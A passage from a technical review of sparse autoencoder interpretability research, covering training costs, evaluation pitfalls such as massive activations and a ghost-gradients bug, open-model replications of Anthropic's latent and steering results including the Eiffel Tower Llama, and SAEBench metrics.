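Wider dictionaries take more computation to train because each token requires more arithmetic and training needs more tokens before the error stops falling. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so doubling the width takes about 1.5 times as many tokens and three times as much computation. This estimate doesn't cover how much data a second run needs to find the same latents. They also found that the highest usable learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the width, so a rate that works for a small SAE can make a wide one fail to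 converge.

SAEs can also be trained on smaller budgets. Bloom described his SAEs for GPT-2 small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. His earlier runs, with about 50,000 latents and a billion tokens, each took 20 hours and might have cost $10 on a rented GPU. With 25,000 latents and 300 million tokens, he got similar results in three hours. In the home project on Qwen, each training run took about 30 hours on a desktop Mac, and labeling the latents took another 20.

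### Checking the result

The next step is to count how often each latent is active, because the loss can fall without producing a usable SAE. Bloom expects most latents in a healthy SAE to be active on between one token in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Latents active on more than one token in 100 are usually hard to interpret but greatly improve reconstruction, and Bloom says they gave some of his earlier runs "deceptively good looking statistics".

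The researcher next splices the SAE into the model, replacing the original activation with the reconstruction, and measures how much worse the model predicts text. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 without an SAE. Five of Bloom's twelve SAEs gave these results:

| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Latents not dead | Loss with the SAE spliced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
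| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 86% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.8% | 33 | 98% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

Explained variance is a poor guide to how much an SAE harms the model's predictions. The layer 9 SAE explains less variance than the layer 3 SAE but harms predictions slightly less. The layer 11 SAE explains more variance than the layer 9 SAE but harms predictions the most.

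A low spliced loss doesn't guarantee a good SAE either. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes an SAE for GPT-2 XL that raised the model's loss only from 2.88 to 3.06, but most of its 131,072 latents were dead, and the team did not consider it a particularly good SAE.

Labelling comes last. It is possible only if the researcher has kept a record of which token in which passage produced each activation.

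### A few very large activations

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have activations far larger than the others. Early layers write these massive activations into a few coordinates, and later layers use them to direct attention to a default target token. If the training data includes these activations, they can distort both the SAE and its scores.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten open models from four families plus GPT-2. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance was along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that rebuilds this direction well gets a high explained variance almost regardless of how it handles everything else. If the direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it nearly perfectly, then

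$$\text{unexplained share overall} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained share outside the direction}$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, $w$ is just under 0.999. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, but that is only about 0.04% of the total variance, so the reported explained variance was 99.96%. For Gemma 2 2B, where $w$ is 0.78 at layer 13, the same formula gives an error outside the main direction about 4.6 times the reported error.

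Delisle and Tan then tested released SAEs. The table gives the unexplained share outside the main direction divided by the overall unexplained share. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, so the usual score is also accurate outside the main direction.

| SAEs | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 small SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 (medians) |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 (median) |
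| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 (median) |
| Qwen-Scope, all activations | 98.8 (median) |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme activations removed, early and middle layers | About 1.03 |

Much of the difference comes from preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs work on activations scaled to length one, which shrinks the massive ones to the size of the rest. When Delisle and Tan measured the error of one of these SAEs in the original units, its ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.

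The Qwen team removed activations of extreme length before training but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations at the layers they tested and lowered the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. The exact cutoff therefore matters little at those layers, but two groups could get very different scores for the same SAE if only one of them filters. Dropping the first token is not always a substitute. It cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

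Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. Suppose the main direction is $(1, 0)$ and an activation is $(100, 0)$. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ can reconstruct it with a value of 100. Two latents with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ can also reconstruct it with values of 62.5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions have the same reconstruction error, so TopK training doesn't favor the single latent as long as both fit within its limit on active latents. An L1 penalty does favor the single latent, because the penalty is proportional to 100 for one latent and 125 for two.

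In practice, TopK SAEs often split the direction among dozens of latents, and the split changes with the random seed. Removing one of these latents disrupts the cancellation and worsens the model's predictions, so the latent looks important. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most harm had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Researchers who choose latents by the effect of removing them are therefore likely to study some of the least reproducible ones.

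Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the component along the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for Qwen and two other models had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for this direction. Labels for the most important latents also improved in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but got worse in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude latents aligned with the main direction from the ranking, which removes less than 4% of the latents.

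The SAEs in these experiments were small and were trained for about 16 passes over the same 5 million Wikipedia activations. The improvement may be larger or smaller for an SAE trained on billions of tokens. The figures for the released suites do not depend on this training recipe.

### Scales that depend on convention

A latent's activation value means little without the length of its decoder direction. A latent with a value of 2.75 and the direction $(1, 0)$ adds the same vector to the reconstruction as one with a value of 27.5 and the direction $(0.1, 0)$. Some groups don't fix the lengths at one, so their SAEs can give different values for what is in effect the same latent.

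Differences in latent scale matter most for steering, because setting a latent to 10 can change the model's activations slightly in one SAE and drastically in another. Templeton and colleagues instead set latents to a multiple of their highest observed value, which avoids the problem if the original and reproducing teams measure that maximum on similar text. Scaling the SAE's inputs also affects steering strength. If the SAE works with activations of length one and the model's activation has a length of 100, an edit that isn't scaled back up is 100 times too weak.

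The effect of the L1 penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation multiplies the squared error by four but the penalty only by two, so the same constant $\lambda$ enforces sparsity half as strongly. Activations in GPT-2 small grow with depth, and Bloom used one constant for all 12 layers. He credits Georg Lang with pointing out that this weakened the pressure for sparsity in later layers. That would explain at least some of the rise in L0 from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, so the rise may reflect a training setting rather than a property of GPT-2.

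### Dead latents and the ghost-gradients bug

A ReLU latent receives no gradient from tokens on which it is inactive, so a latent that becomes inactive on every token stays inactive, or "dead." Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. At that rate, the 73,728-latent Gemma SAE would have about 7,400 working latents. Two groups could therefore report the same width but have very different numbers of working latents.

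Gao and colleagues reduce the number of dead latents by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and adding a loss term that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Bloom also found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training kept more latents alive. He had previously used resampling, which resets dead latents at intervals during training. Each reset made the loss jump, and it took further training to bring it back down.

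Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as an alternative. The training code runs the dead latents a second time, with an exponential function in place of ReLU, and trains their output to fit the remaining error. The exponential's slope is never zero, so even a latent far below its threshold receives a small gradient.

Bloom's code applied ReLU before taking the exponential. If a dead latent has a value of −2 before ReLU, the correct calculation gives $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, which changes if the encoder changes. The code instead turned −2 into 0 and then into $e^0 = 1$. Because it gave 1 for every negative value, the encoder weights of a dead latent still had no gradient, and the method could not work.

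Bloom published the SAEs with very few dead latents in the later layers and attributed much of this to ghost gradients. By the next day, someone had pointed out the error in his implementation. He investigated and found that the SAEs were still quite good, but that the later layers had few dead latents because he had halved the dictionary size at about the time he added ghost gradients. A smaller dictionary has fewer dead latents anyway. A correct version of ghost gradients reduced the number further. In the released SAEs for the first four layers, between 14% and 20% of latents are dead.

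The bug did little harm to the SAEs, but it undermined the explanation of why they were good. Anyone who had copied the recipe with a large dictionary and relied on ghost gradients to prevent dead features would have got a worse result for no obvious reason.

### Two individual attempts

Two people working alone tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.2 3B, and both documented their problems. The earlier project, from November 2024, is the one Neel Nanda commented on. Its developer, who posts as PaulPauls, built the entire pipeline, from recording activations to steering. According to Best of AI's *PaulPauls/llama3_interpretability_sae* (2024), the project used a TopK SAE, an extra loss against dead latents and a version of OpenWebText processed one sentence at a time. Processing each sentence separately probably excluded any latent that depends on an earlier sentence.

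The *llama3_interpretability_sae* project stored all 3.2 terabytes of activations instead of streaming them. According to SourcePulse, training was robust, but steering was weak and inconsistent. The project also used a smaller dataset than comparable academic work. The weak steering is therefore poor evidence against Anthropic's claim, since the text, the SAE or the choice of latents could each be responsible.

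In *Show HN*, PaulPauls was asked how the project evaluated its SAEs. He replied that choosing metrics was an open research question that could have taken several more months, and that the first release used a simple approach. There was little follow-up, and RepositoryStats' *PaulPauls / llama3_interpretability_sae* (2024) lists the code as archived about a month after it appeared.

Pesjak had more success with steering in *Scaling Monosemanticity on a Small LLaMA (and What Broke Along the Way)*. This SAE had 65,536 latents and used plain ReLU with an L1 penalty. One latent was active on phrases typical of clinical trials, such as "patients were randomized" and "double-blind", and a medical latent was active on both English and Spanish text. Strengthening the medical latent made the model more likely to write about diagnoses and patients. Strengthening another latent led to more completions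 with stereotyped roles, such as a female nurse and a male doctor.

Pesjak selected these examples, and did not count how many latents were interpretable or compare them with random directions. The examples support the modest claim that a basic SAE trained on a small open model can produce some latents with recognisable meanings and effects. Pesjak makes this same claim, and does not claim to have reproduced Anthropic's scale or guarantees.

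Pesjak spent much of the effort on faults that could be mistaken for results. Many latents were dead, and others were active on commas, line breaks or the word "the", so the SAE looked sparse but revealed little. The penalty constant needed much finer adjustment than expected. At one point batch size seemed to have no effect, because the validation code ignored the setting and loaded whole files of about 81,000 activations. One 48-hour job ran out of memory and failed without warning.

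The choice between base and instruction-tuned weights also affected the automated labels, which were nonsense fragments with the base model and coherent with the tuned one. Pesjak doesn't isolate the cause, which could be the activations, the text or the way the software loaded the weights. Anyone comparing label quality between two SAEs would need to rule out such a difference first.

### What others need in order to retrain an SAE

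Some releases disclose much of what someone needs to retrain an SAE. Han's download page for an SAE on Llama 3 8B gives the site, the width, the dataset and the number of tokens, and links to a log of the run. Bloom's logs list more than 30 settings per run. But settings are not enough without code. A log would have recorded that ghost gradients were on in Bloom's runs, and Pesjak's configuration included a batch size that the validation code never used.

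A paper whose SAE others can retrain should give:

- the exact model weights, including whether they are base or tuned, and the software that loaded them
- the layer and site, with the numbering convention
- the dataset and the sample drawn from it, the number of tokens, the length of the passages and the treatment of special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text
- any filter on the activations, with its cutoff, and whether the reported scores use the same filter
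- the scaling of the inputs and of the decoder directions, with any constants needed to undo it
- the type of SAE, its width, the sparsity setting and the L0 that resulted
- the starting weights, seed, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of steps and buffer size
- the method of preventing dead latents, the definition of "dead" and the share of latents that were dead at the end
- the model's loss with the original activation, with the reconstruction and with the activation wiped, all on the same named text
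- the explained variance with and without the dominant direction
- the model and prompt that produced the labels, and how the passages shown to it were chosen
- the version of the training code that produced the released weights

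## Repeating Anthropic's demonstrations on open models

### The one-layer result

Neel Nanda's replication was the earliest and the closest to its original. His one-layer model had 2,048 MLP neurons, compared with 512 in the one Bricken and colleagues used. He described the work in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) and released the trained weights and code.

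Nanda's evidence that the latents were interpretable is thin. He set aside the 60% of the dictionary's latents that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, looked at the first eight of the rest, and judged that six seemed interpretable. He presents this as an anecdote, and six out of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

He also measured more carefully whether the latents just corresponded to individual neurons. For each latent he had kept, he calculated how much of its decoder direction came from the few neurons with the largest weights. About 92% of the latents drew on many neurons, 4% mainly on one and 4% on about ten. This supports the original claim by Bricken and colleagues that SAEs find directions that nobody would see by looking at single neurons.

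The rarely active latents were surprising. In the Anthropic SAE that Nanda used for comparison, 4% of latents were dead and 7% were rarely active. In his own SAE, none were dead and 60% were rarely active, possibly because he used a simpler method to reset inactive latents during training. Removing all the rarely active latents lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. Puzzlingly, these latents shared nearly the same encoder direction, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Their decoder directions had little in common. On one input, 95% of the group was active at once.

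Nanda then trained a second SAE from another seed, and its rare latents had almost the same average direction as the first's (a cosine similarity of 0.96). He took this as a sign that the direction wasn't an accident of one training run. When he forced the weights to stay perpendicular to it, the new SAE formed another group of rare latents that shared a different direction. A reader of the post suggested that the sparsity penalty pushes useless latents to be active as rarely as possible, and that latents under the same pressure end up pointing the same way. That would explain both results, since blocking the best direction would push the latents to the next best. Nanda found the argument persuasive. He also reported that a two-layer model gave him far fewer rare latents, but he had changed where he read the activations too.

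Anthropic's researchers had met the same problem. In *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan credit Nanda with noticing the similar encoder directions, and recall that most latents in very wide SAEs ended up in the rare group. Nanda's 60% is therefore closer to the original than the comparison with 7% suggests.

### Coffee latents in Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet on an open model. They used Llama Scope's narrower residual-stream SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, at every layer of the base model, and labeled the latents with OpenAI's o4-mini. Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, was instruction-tuned, and Anthropic's widest SAE had about 1,000 times as many latents, but Anthropic studied only one layer.

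The researchers' counterpart to Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent is a layer 18 latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a paragraph about a café, it was active on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". It was also active on coffee words in German and Japanese translations of the paragraph. They then wrote a few sentences for each of the four grades of relevance in Templeton and colleagues' rubric. The lowest grade included a sentence about vacuum energy, and the highest included one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Average and maximum activation both rose with each grade.

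Anthropic started this test with text that activated a latent, whereas Ronge and colleagues started with the latent's description and wrote text to fit it. Their handful of sentences can show that the latent responds to coffee, but not what else activates it in ordinary text.

They found problems with other labels they checked. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they steered strongly against it, Llama completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent with a label about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on a photographer's exposure settings.

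The coffin case is stronger evidence against the label than against the latent. A label such as "words beginning with coff" would have predicted both what activates the latent and how it affects the output. The latent is also near the end of the network, where latents tend to reflect the tokens the model is about to generate. Ronge and colleagues reply that the goal was to extract human concepts, and that a string of letters isn't one. The Morocco latent supports their view better because it comes from layer 18, in the middle of the network, where researchers expect more abstract latents.

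Similar labels were another problem. More than 150 labels across the 32 layers mention coffee, and five of those latents are in layer 18. For each of the five, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Sauvignon Blanc" for wine and coffee. They recorded how active all five latents were on every term and rescaled the results so that latents with large values would not dominate. If the labels captured real differences, the highest number in each column should be the one in bold:

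| Latent | Terms for drinks | Terms for coffee in general | Terms for coffee experiences | Terms for cafés | Terms for cultural significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.5 | 4.16 |
| Coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
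| Coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

This is true of two of the five columns, and with random labels it would be true of one on average. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions can't be used to tell the latents apart. The café latent is a partial exception, since its own terms activated it more than any others did.

The test disadvantaged latents that depend on context, because most of the terms stood alone. The drinks latent, for instance, is active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it can be distinguished from the others in running text, though they do confirm that its label is wrong. A latent in layer 17 depended on context in a more sensible way. It was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in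 "zebras from Africa".

Some latents had activity unrelated to any topic. One labelled as references to climate change was active on 97% of tokens. Others, including one with a label about weight loss, reached values of 100 to 245 on the marker that opens every text, far above their values on ordinary words. A likely cause is the very large activations that many models produce on the first token, described earlier, since reconstructing them requires some latents with large values. Anyone who ranks latents by their highest activation, or sets steering strength as a multiple of it, should exclude this marker first.

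### Steering with one latent

Some of the changes Anthropic produced by steering were small and specific. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its highest activation, Claude's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

By early 2024, researchers had produced comparable effects in open models. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda found that steering GPT-2 XL with a single anger latent did better than an existing steering vector on at least one measure and no worse on the others. Their results for weddings were mixed. When they passed the existing wedding vector through the SAE, the reconstruction steered slightly worse than the original.

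Ronge and colleagues also steered Llama successfully. With the layer 18 coffee latent at a strength of 2, the prompt "My favorite drink is" led to coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, a description of a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast no longer led to coffee. A latent for regret and mourning turned cheerful openings into sad stories, and one for hypothetical statements filled the output with "would have". Other cases went less smoothly:

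| Label | Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | A hummingbird | An American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

At a strength of 8, steering with the coffee and health latent also began to break the grammar. The tennis latent needed a strength of only 2, while the one for hypothetical statements needed 15, so a setting that works for one latent may be useless for another. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

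The paper defines its steering strength in two ways. The main text multiplies the latent's activation by the coefficient and adds the result to the original value. An inactive latent would then stay at zero whatever the coefficient, so this method could hardly have put sadness into cheerful prompts. In the appendix, the coefficient multiplies the latent's direction, which fits the results better. If that is right, the experiments used addition, although the paper calls it clamping, and a strength of 5 does not mean five times the latent's highest activation. Readers can't compare these strengths directly with Anthropic's.

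Each result in the table is also a single 70-token completion, generated with some randomness and the same seed. Any small change to the activations can affect which word the model picks. The soccer output at a strength of 1 may be a side effect of the tennis latent, or a random direction of the same length might have produced it too. Ronge and colleagues did not compare the latent with a random direction.

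They say they lacked the resources to be exhaustive or even representative, but argue that a few easily found failures are already cause for concern if people are to rely on a method where safety is at stake. This is a good reason not to trust a label without checking it. But both the successes and the failures were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate what share of Llama Scope's latents have wrong labels or steer badly.

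Anthropic's own researchers had become more cautious by then. Ronge and colleagues note that Durmus and colleagues (2024) treated automated labels as hypotheses and found that latents related to discrimination did not always raise or lower it predictably. Durmus and colleagues also tested 29 latents and found that steering them at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ronge and colleagues object that a latent with no effect would also pass this test.

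### Golden Gate Claude and its open counterpart

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours. Anthropic had turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model, which became known as Golden Gate Claude, brought the bridge into most of its answers. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It was also likely to say it looked like the bridge. Anthropic stressed that it had neither given the model instructions nor fine-tuned it, and warned that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

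When David Louapre published *The Eiffel Tower Llama* in November 2025, he knew of no public reproduction of the demonstration. He used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE that Andy Arditi had trained on layer 15 for research on misaligned personas. According to Neuronpedia, the SAE has 131,072 latents. Louapre found one that was clearly about the Eiffel Tower, with a highest recorded activation of 4.77.

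| | Golden Gate Claude | Eiffel Tower Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned |
| Latents in the SAE | About 34 million | 131,072 |
| Site | Residual stream, halfway through | Residual stream, layer 15 of 32 |
| Strength, relative to the latent's highest activation | 5 to 10 times, on Louapre's reading of Anthropic's paper | About 1.8 times |
| Method | Clamping | Adding at first, then clamping |
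| Evidence | Examples and a public demonstration | Ratings of answers to 400 prompts |

Louapre first tried steering by hand. When he asked the model who it was, it claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. But when he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 made the model mention the Eiffel Tower, as he wanted. Anthropic's range of 5 to 10 times the highest activation would mean a strength between about 24 and 48, but almost everything above 20 was gibberish.

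To find the best strength, he tried a range of values and had a language model, gpt-oss, give each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and fluency. He took this scheme from AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Below a strength of 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower increasingly often, but the other two scores fell. Above 10, it produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5.

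A strength of 8.5 makes sense given the typical length of an activation in this model, which is roughly equal to the layer number, so about 15 at layer 15. Steering at that strength adds a vector a little over half as long as the activation. Anthropic's range would add a vector 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the activation, which would outweigh everything else the activation contained.

### A score of 0.44

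Louapre then compared the steered model with an unsteered one whose system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. On 400 prompts, the steered model's average ratings were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the prompted model.

The overall score uses the harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the numbers is low. For the three averages it would be

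$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1.03} + \frac{1}{1.35} + \frac{1}{0.78}} \approx 1.00$$

which is more than twice the reported 0.44. The difference arises because Louapre calculated a harmonic mean for each answer and then averaged the results. An answer with a single zero gets an overall score of zero. Suppose that one answer ignores the tower but is otherwise perfect (0, 2, 2), and another talks about nothing else but is barely readable (2, 1, 0). The average ratings are 1, 1.5 and 1, and their harmonic mean is about 1.1. Yet both answers score zero, so the average score is zero too.

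The score also gives a minimum for how often steering failed completely. An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, because its lowest possible ratings are 1, 1 and 1. With an average score of 0.44, at most 44% of the answers avoided a zero. The other 56% or more left out the tower, ignored the instruction or were unreadable. This can't be seen from the average ratings, because a model that gave mediocre answers every time could have the same averages.

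Louapre then improved the procedure, as the next part describes, and steering got noticeably better. He charts the later scores without giving numbers, but he mentions that about 20% of prompts led to at least one zero. This can't refer to the original version, where the share was at least 56%. If it refers to an improved version scored in the same way, the average must be between 0.8 and 1.6, which is below the prompted model's 1.67. Louapre agrees that the simple instruction still worked better.

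Other people have also tried the result. In AI Weirdness' *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower*, the model is asked about its physical form and describes a tower about 50 metres high, less than a sixth of the Eiffel Tower's real height. It then writes "I'm not here to share my own design" and offers to help the user learn about theirs. The exchange clearly shows both the obsession with the tower and the loss of coherence that the ratings measured.

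### Adding and clamping

Let $v$ be the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ the strength. The simplest way to steer is to add the direction to the activation:

$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha v$$

Clamping sets the amount of the direction to a fixed value. In Louapre's version, the code first removes whatever the activation already has along $v$:

$$x \rightarrow x + (\alpha - x \cdot v)\,v$$

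With a strength of 8.5, adding raises an activation that already has 3 units along $v$ to 11.5, and one that has −2 to 6.5. Clamping sets both to 8.5. The useful range in this model is only a few units wide, so this difference could decide whether an answer works.

Louapre expected clamping to help for two reasons. Once the model starts writing about the tower, its own words may activate the latent, and adding more could push the model into gibberish. Clamping would prevent this overshoot. The model might also have other latents that suppress the topic when it becomes too strong, and clamping would undo their effect on this direction. The results fit the second explanation better. Preventing overshoot should have improved fluency, but clamping left fluency about the same and made the model mention the tower more often. He did not look for the suppressing latents.

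AxBench had found the opposite for Gemma models, where adding worked better than clamping. Louapre tested one latent in one model, so the concept or the model could explain the disagreement. "Clamping" can also refer to different calculations. Anthropic's version fixes the latent's value, which the SAE's encoder computes using its own direction and bias. In Nanda's replication, the encoder and decoder directions of a typical latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5. When they differ that much, fixing the latent's value is a different edit from fixing the activation's component along the decoder direction.

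Two changes to text generation also helped, improving fluency with no loss on the other two ratings. Louapre lowered the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, from 1.0 to 0.5, and added a penalty for repeating earlier tokens. The AxBench researchers had decided against such a penalty because ordinary users often don't apply one. The penalty stops the model from repeating itself but doesn't make the steering any more precise.

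Using two or eight latents did not work much better than using one. Louapre found 19 latents for the Eiffel Tower in the seven layers that the SAEs covered, kept the eight in the middle layers, and ran an automated search for the best combination of strengths. With more latents, fluency and instruction following improved slightly, but mentions of the tower became a little rarer. The latents may be redundant, since several passages strongly activated both the one in layer 15 and one in layer 19. Or the search may have missed better settings, because the scores varied so much from one answer to the next.

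### Why Claude could take stronger steering

Louapre considers his results broadly in line with Golden Gate Claude's success. It remains unexplained how Anthropic could steer at several times a latent's highest activation without ruining the text.

Part of the gap may come from the unit of measurement. The Eiffel Tower latent's maximum activation is about a third of the typical activation length at its layer. If Claude also tolerated an edit of about half the typical length, a latent whose maximum was only 5% to 10% of that length could safely be set to 5 to 10 times its maximum. Such a low maximum is plausible for an SAE that spreads each activation over many latents. Templeton and colleagues report up to 300 active latents per token on average, and if 300 perpendicular latents contributed equally, each would account for about 6% of the length. A latent's maximum is usually well above its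 typical value, so this calculation shows only that the two results need not conflict. Anthropic would have to publish the latent's maximum and the typical activation length to show whether the unit explains the gap.

The evidence for the most obvious explanation, model size, is weak. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Goodfire demonstrated steering on Llama 3.3 70B, but it used some of its favourite latents, so the demonstration does not establish that larger models are easier to steer. *Mind the Coherence Gap* evaluates a Goodfire tool that steers Llama with several latents at once, and reports significant difficulty keeping the text coherent.

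Anthropic's SAE was 256 times as wide as Arditi's. Ronge and colleagues recount that a single San Francisco latent in Anthropic's smallest SAE split into eleven more specific ones in the largest. But Louapre's latent seems to have been specific enough already, because the passages that activated it most strongly were unambiguously about the Eiffel Tower. Width could still matter if it gave the latent a cleaner decoder direction, which can't be judged from those passages.

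Anthropic also had more latents to choose from, so it could pick one that happened to steer well, while Louapre had a single clear candidate at layer 15. His experiments with eight latents make it less likely that another layer had a much better one, though he never compared the candidates one at a time. Anthropic said only that the layer it used was in the middle of the model.

Finally, nobody has measured the two models in the same way. Anthropic's announcement includes examples of Golden Gate Claude's answers, and a few good examples would make the Eiffel Tower Llama look successful too. Some of the gap could therefore come from comparing selected answers with average ones. Outsiders can't run the 400 prompts on Golden Gate Claude, but they could use Gemma Scope 2 to test size and width separately on the tuned Gemma 3 models.

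## Testing the interpretability scores against random controls and known answers

A few well-chosen latents, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower, can't show how good an SAE is as a whole, so researchers also use automatic scores that cover many latents. A high score may mean that the SAE has found something the language model learned. But it may also come from patterns in the text, or from a dictionary so large that some latent fits almost any concept by chance. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have scored SAEs with random parts and SAEs trained on untrained language models. They have also trained SAEs on artificial data for which they know the right answer.

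### The SAEBench measures

SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen and others, includes most of the commonly used scores, among them reconstruction and autointerp. Its autointerp differs from the original version. A language model uses a latent's label to predict whether the latent is active on each passage, and the score is the share of correct predictions rather than a correlation.

A second measure, k-sparse probing, tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a property that people have labelled, such as whether a text is in French. The code picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, and trains a simple classifier on only those. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts, and guessing would score 0.5. With $k = 1$, a high score means a single latent closely matches the property. The original version uses five datasets. A later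 addition to SAEBench, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each classifier more carefully.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents can correct a biased classifier. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise doctors from biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. It can succeed by detecting gender. The test sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and tries the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

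$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after deletion} - \text{accuracy of the biased classifier}}{\text{accuracy of an unbiased classifier} - \text{accuracy of the biased classifier}}$$

If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 90% and the corrected one 75%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an SAE represents related concepts with separate latents. It trains one classifier for each of four professions, then deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier. If that classifier loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the other three lose an average of 5, the score is $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$.

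RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others. In an example from Korznikov and colleagues, the test copies some latent values from "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The main score, disentanglement, is their average. An edit that did nothing would get 0 for cause and close to 1 for isolation, so a disentanglement score of about 0.5 is no better than making no edit.

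### Artificial data with 3,200 known features

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave every SAE the correct width (3,200) and L0 (20), which nobody can do for a real language model. They then found the latent closest to each feature and counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match.

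When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 of the 3,200 for BatchTopK) but still explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features were present in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

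The SAEs found almost exclusively the commonest features, which helps to explain how they could miss so many and still reconstruct the activations fairly well. With these frequencies, the commonest fraction $q$ of the features accounts for a share of roughly

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

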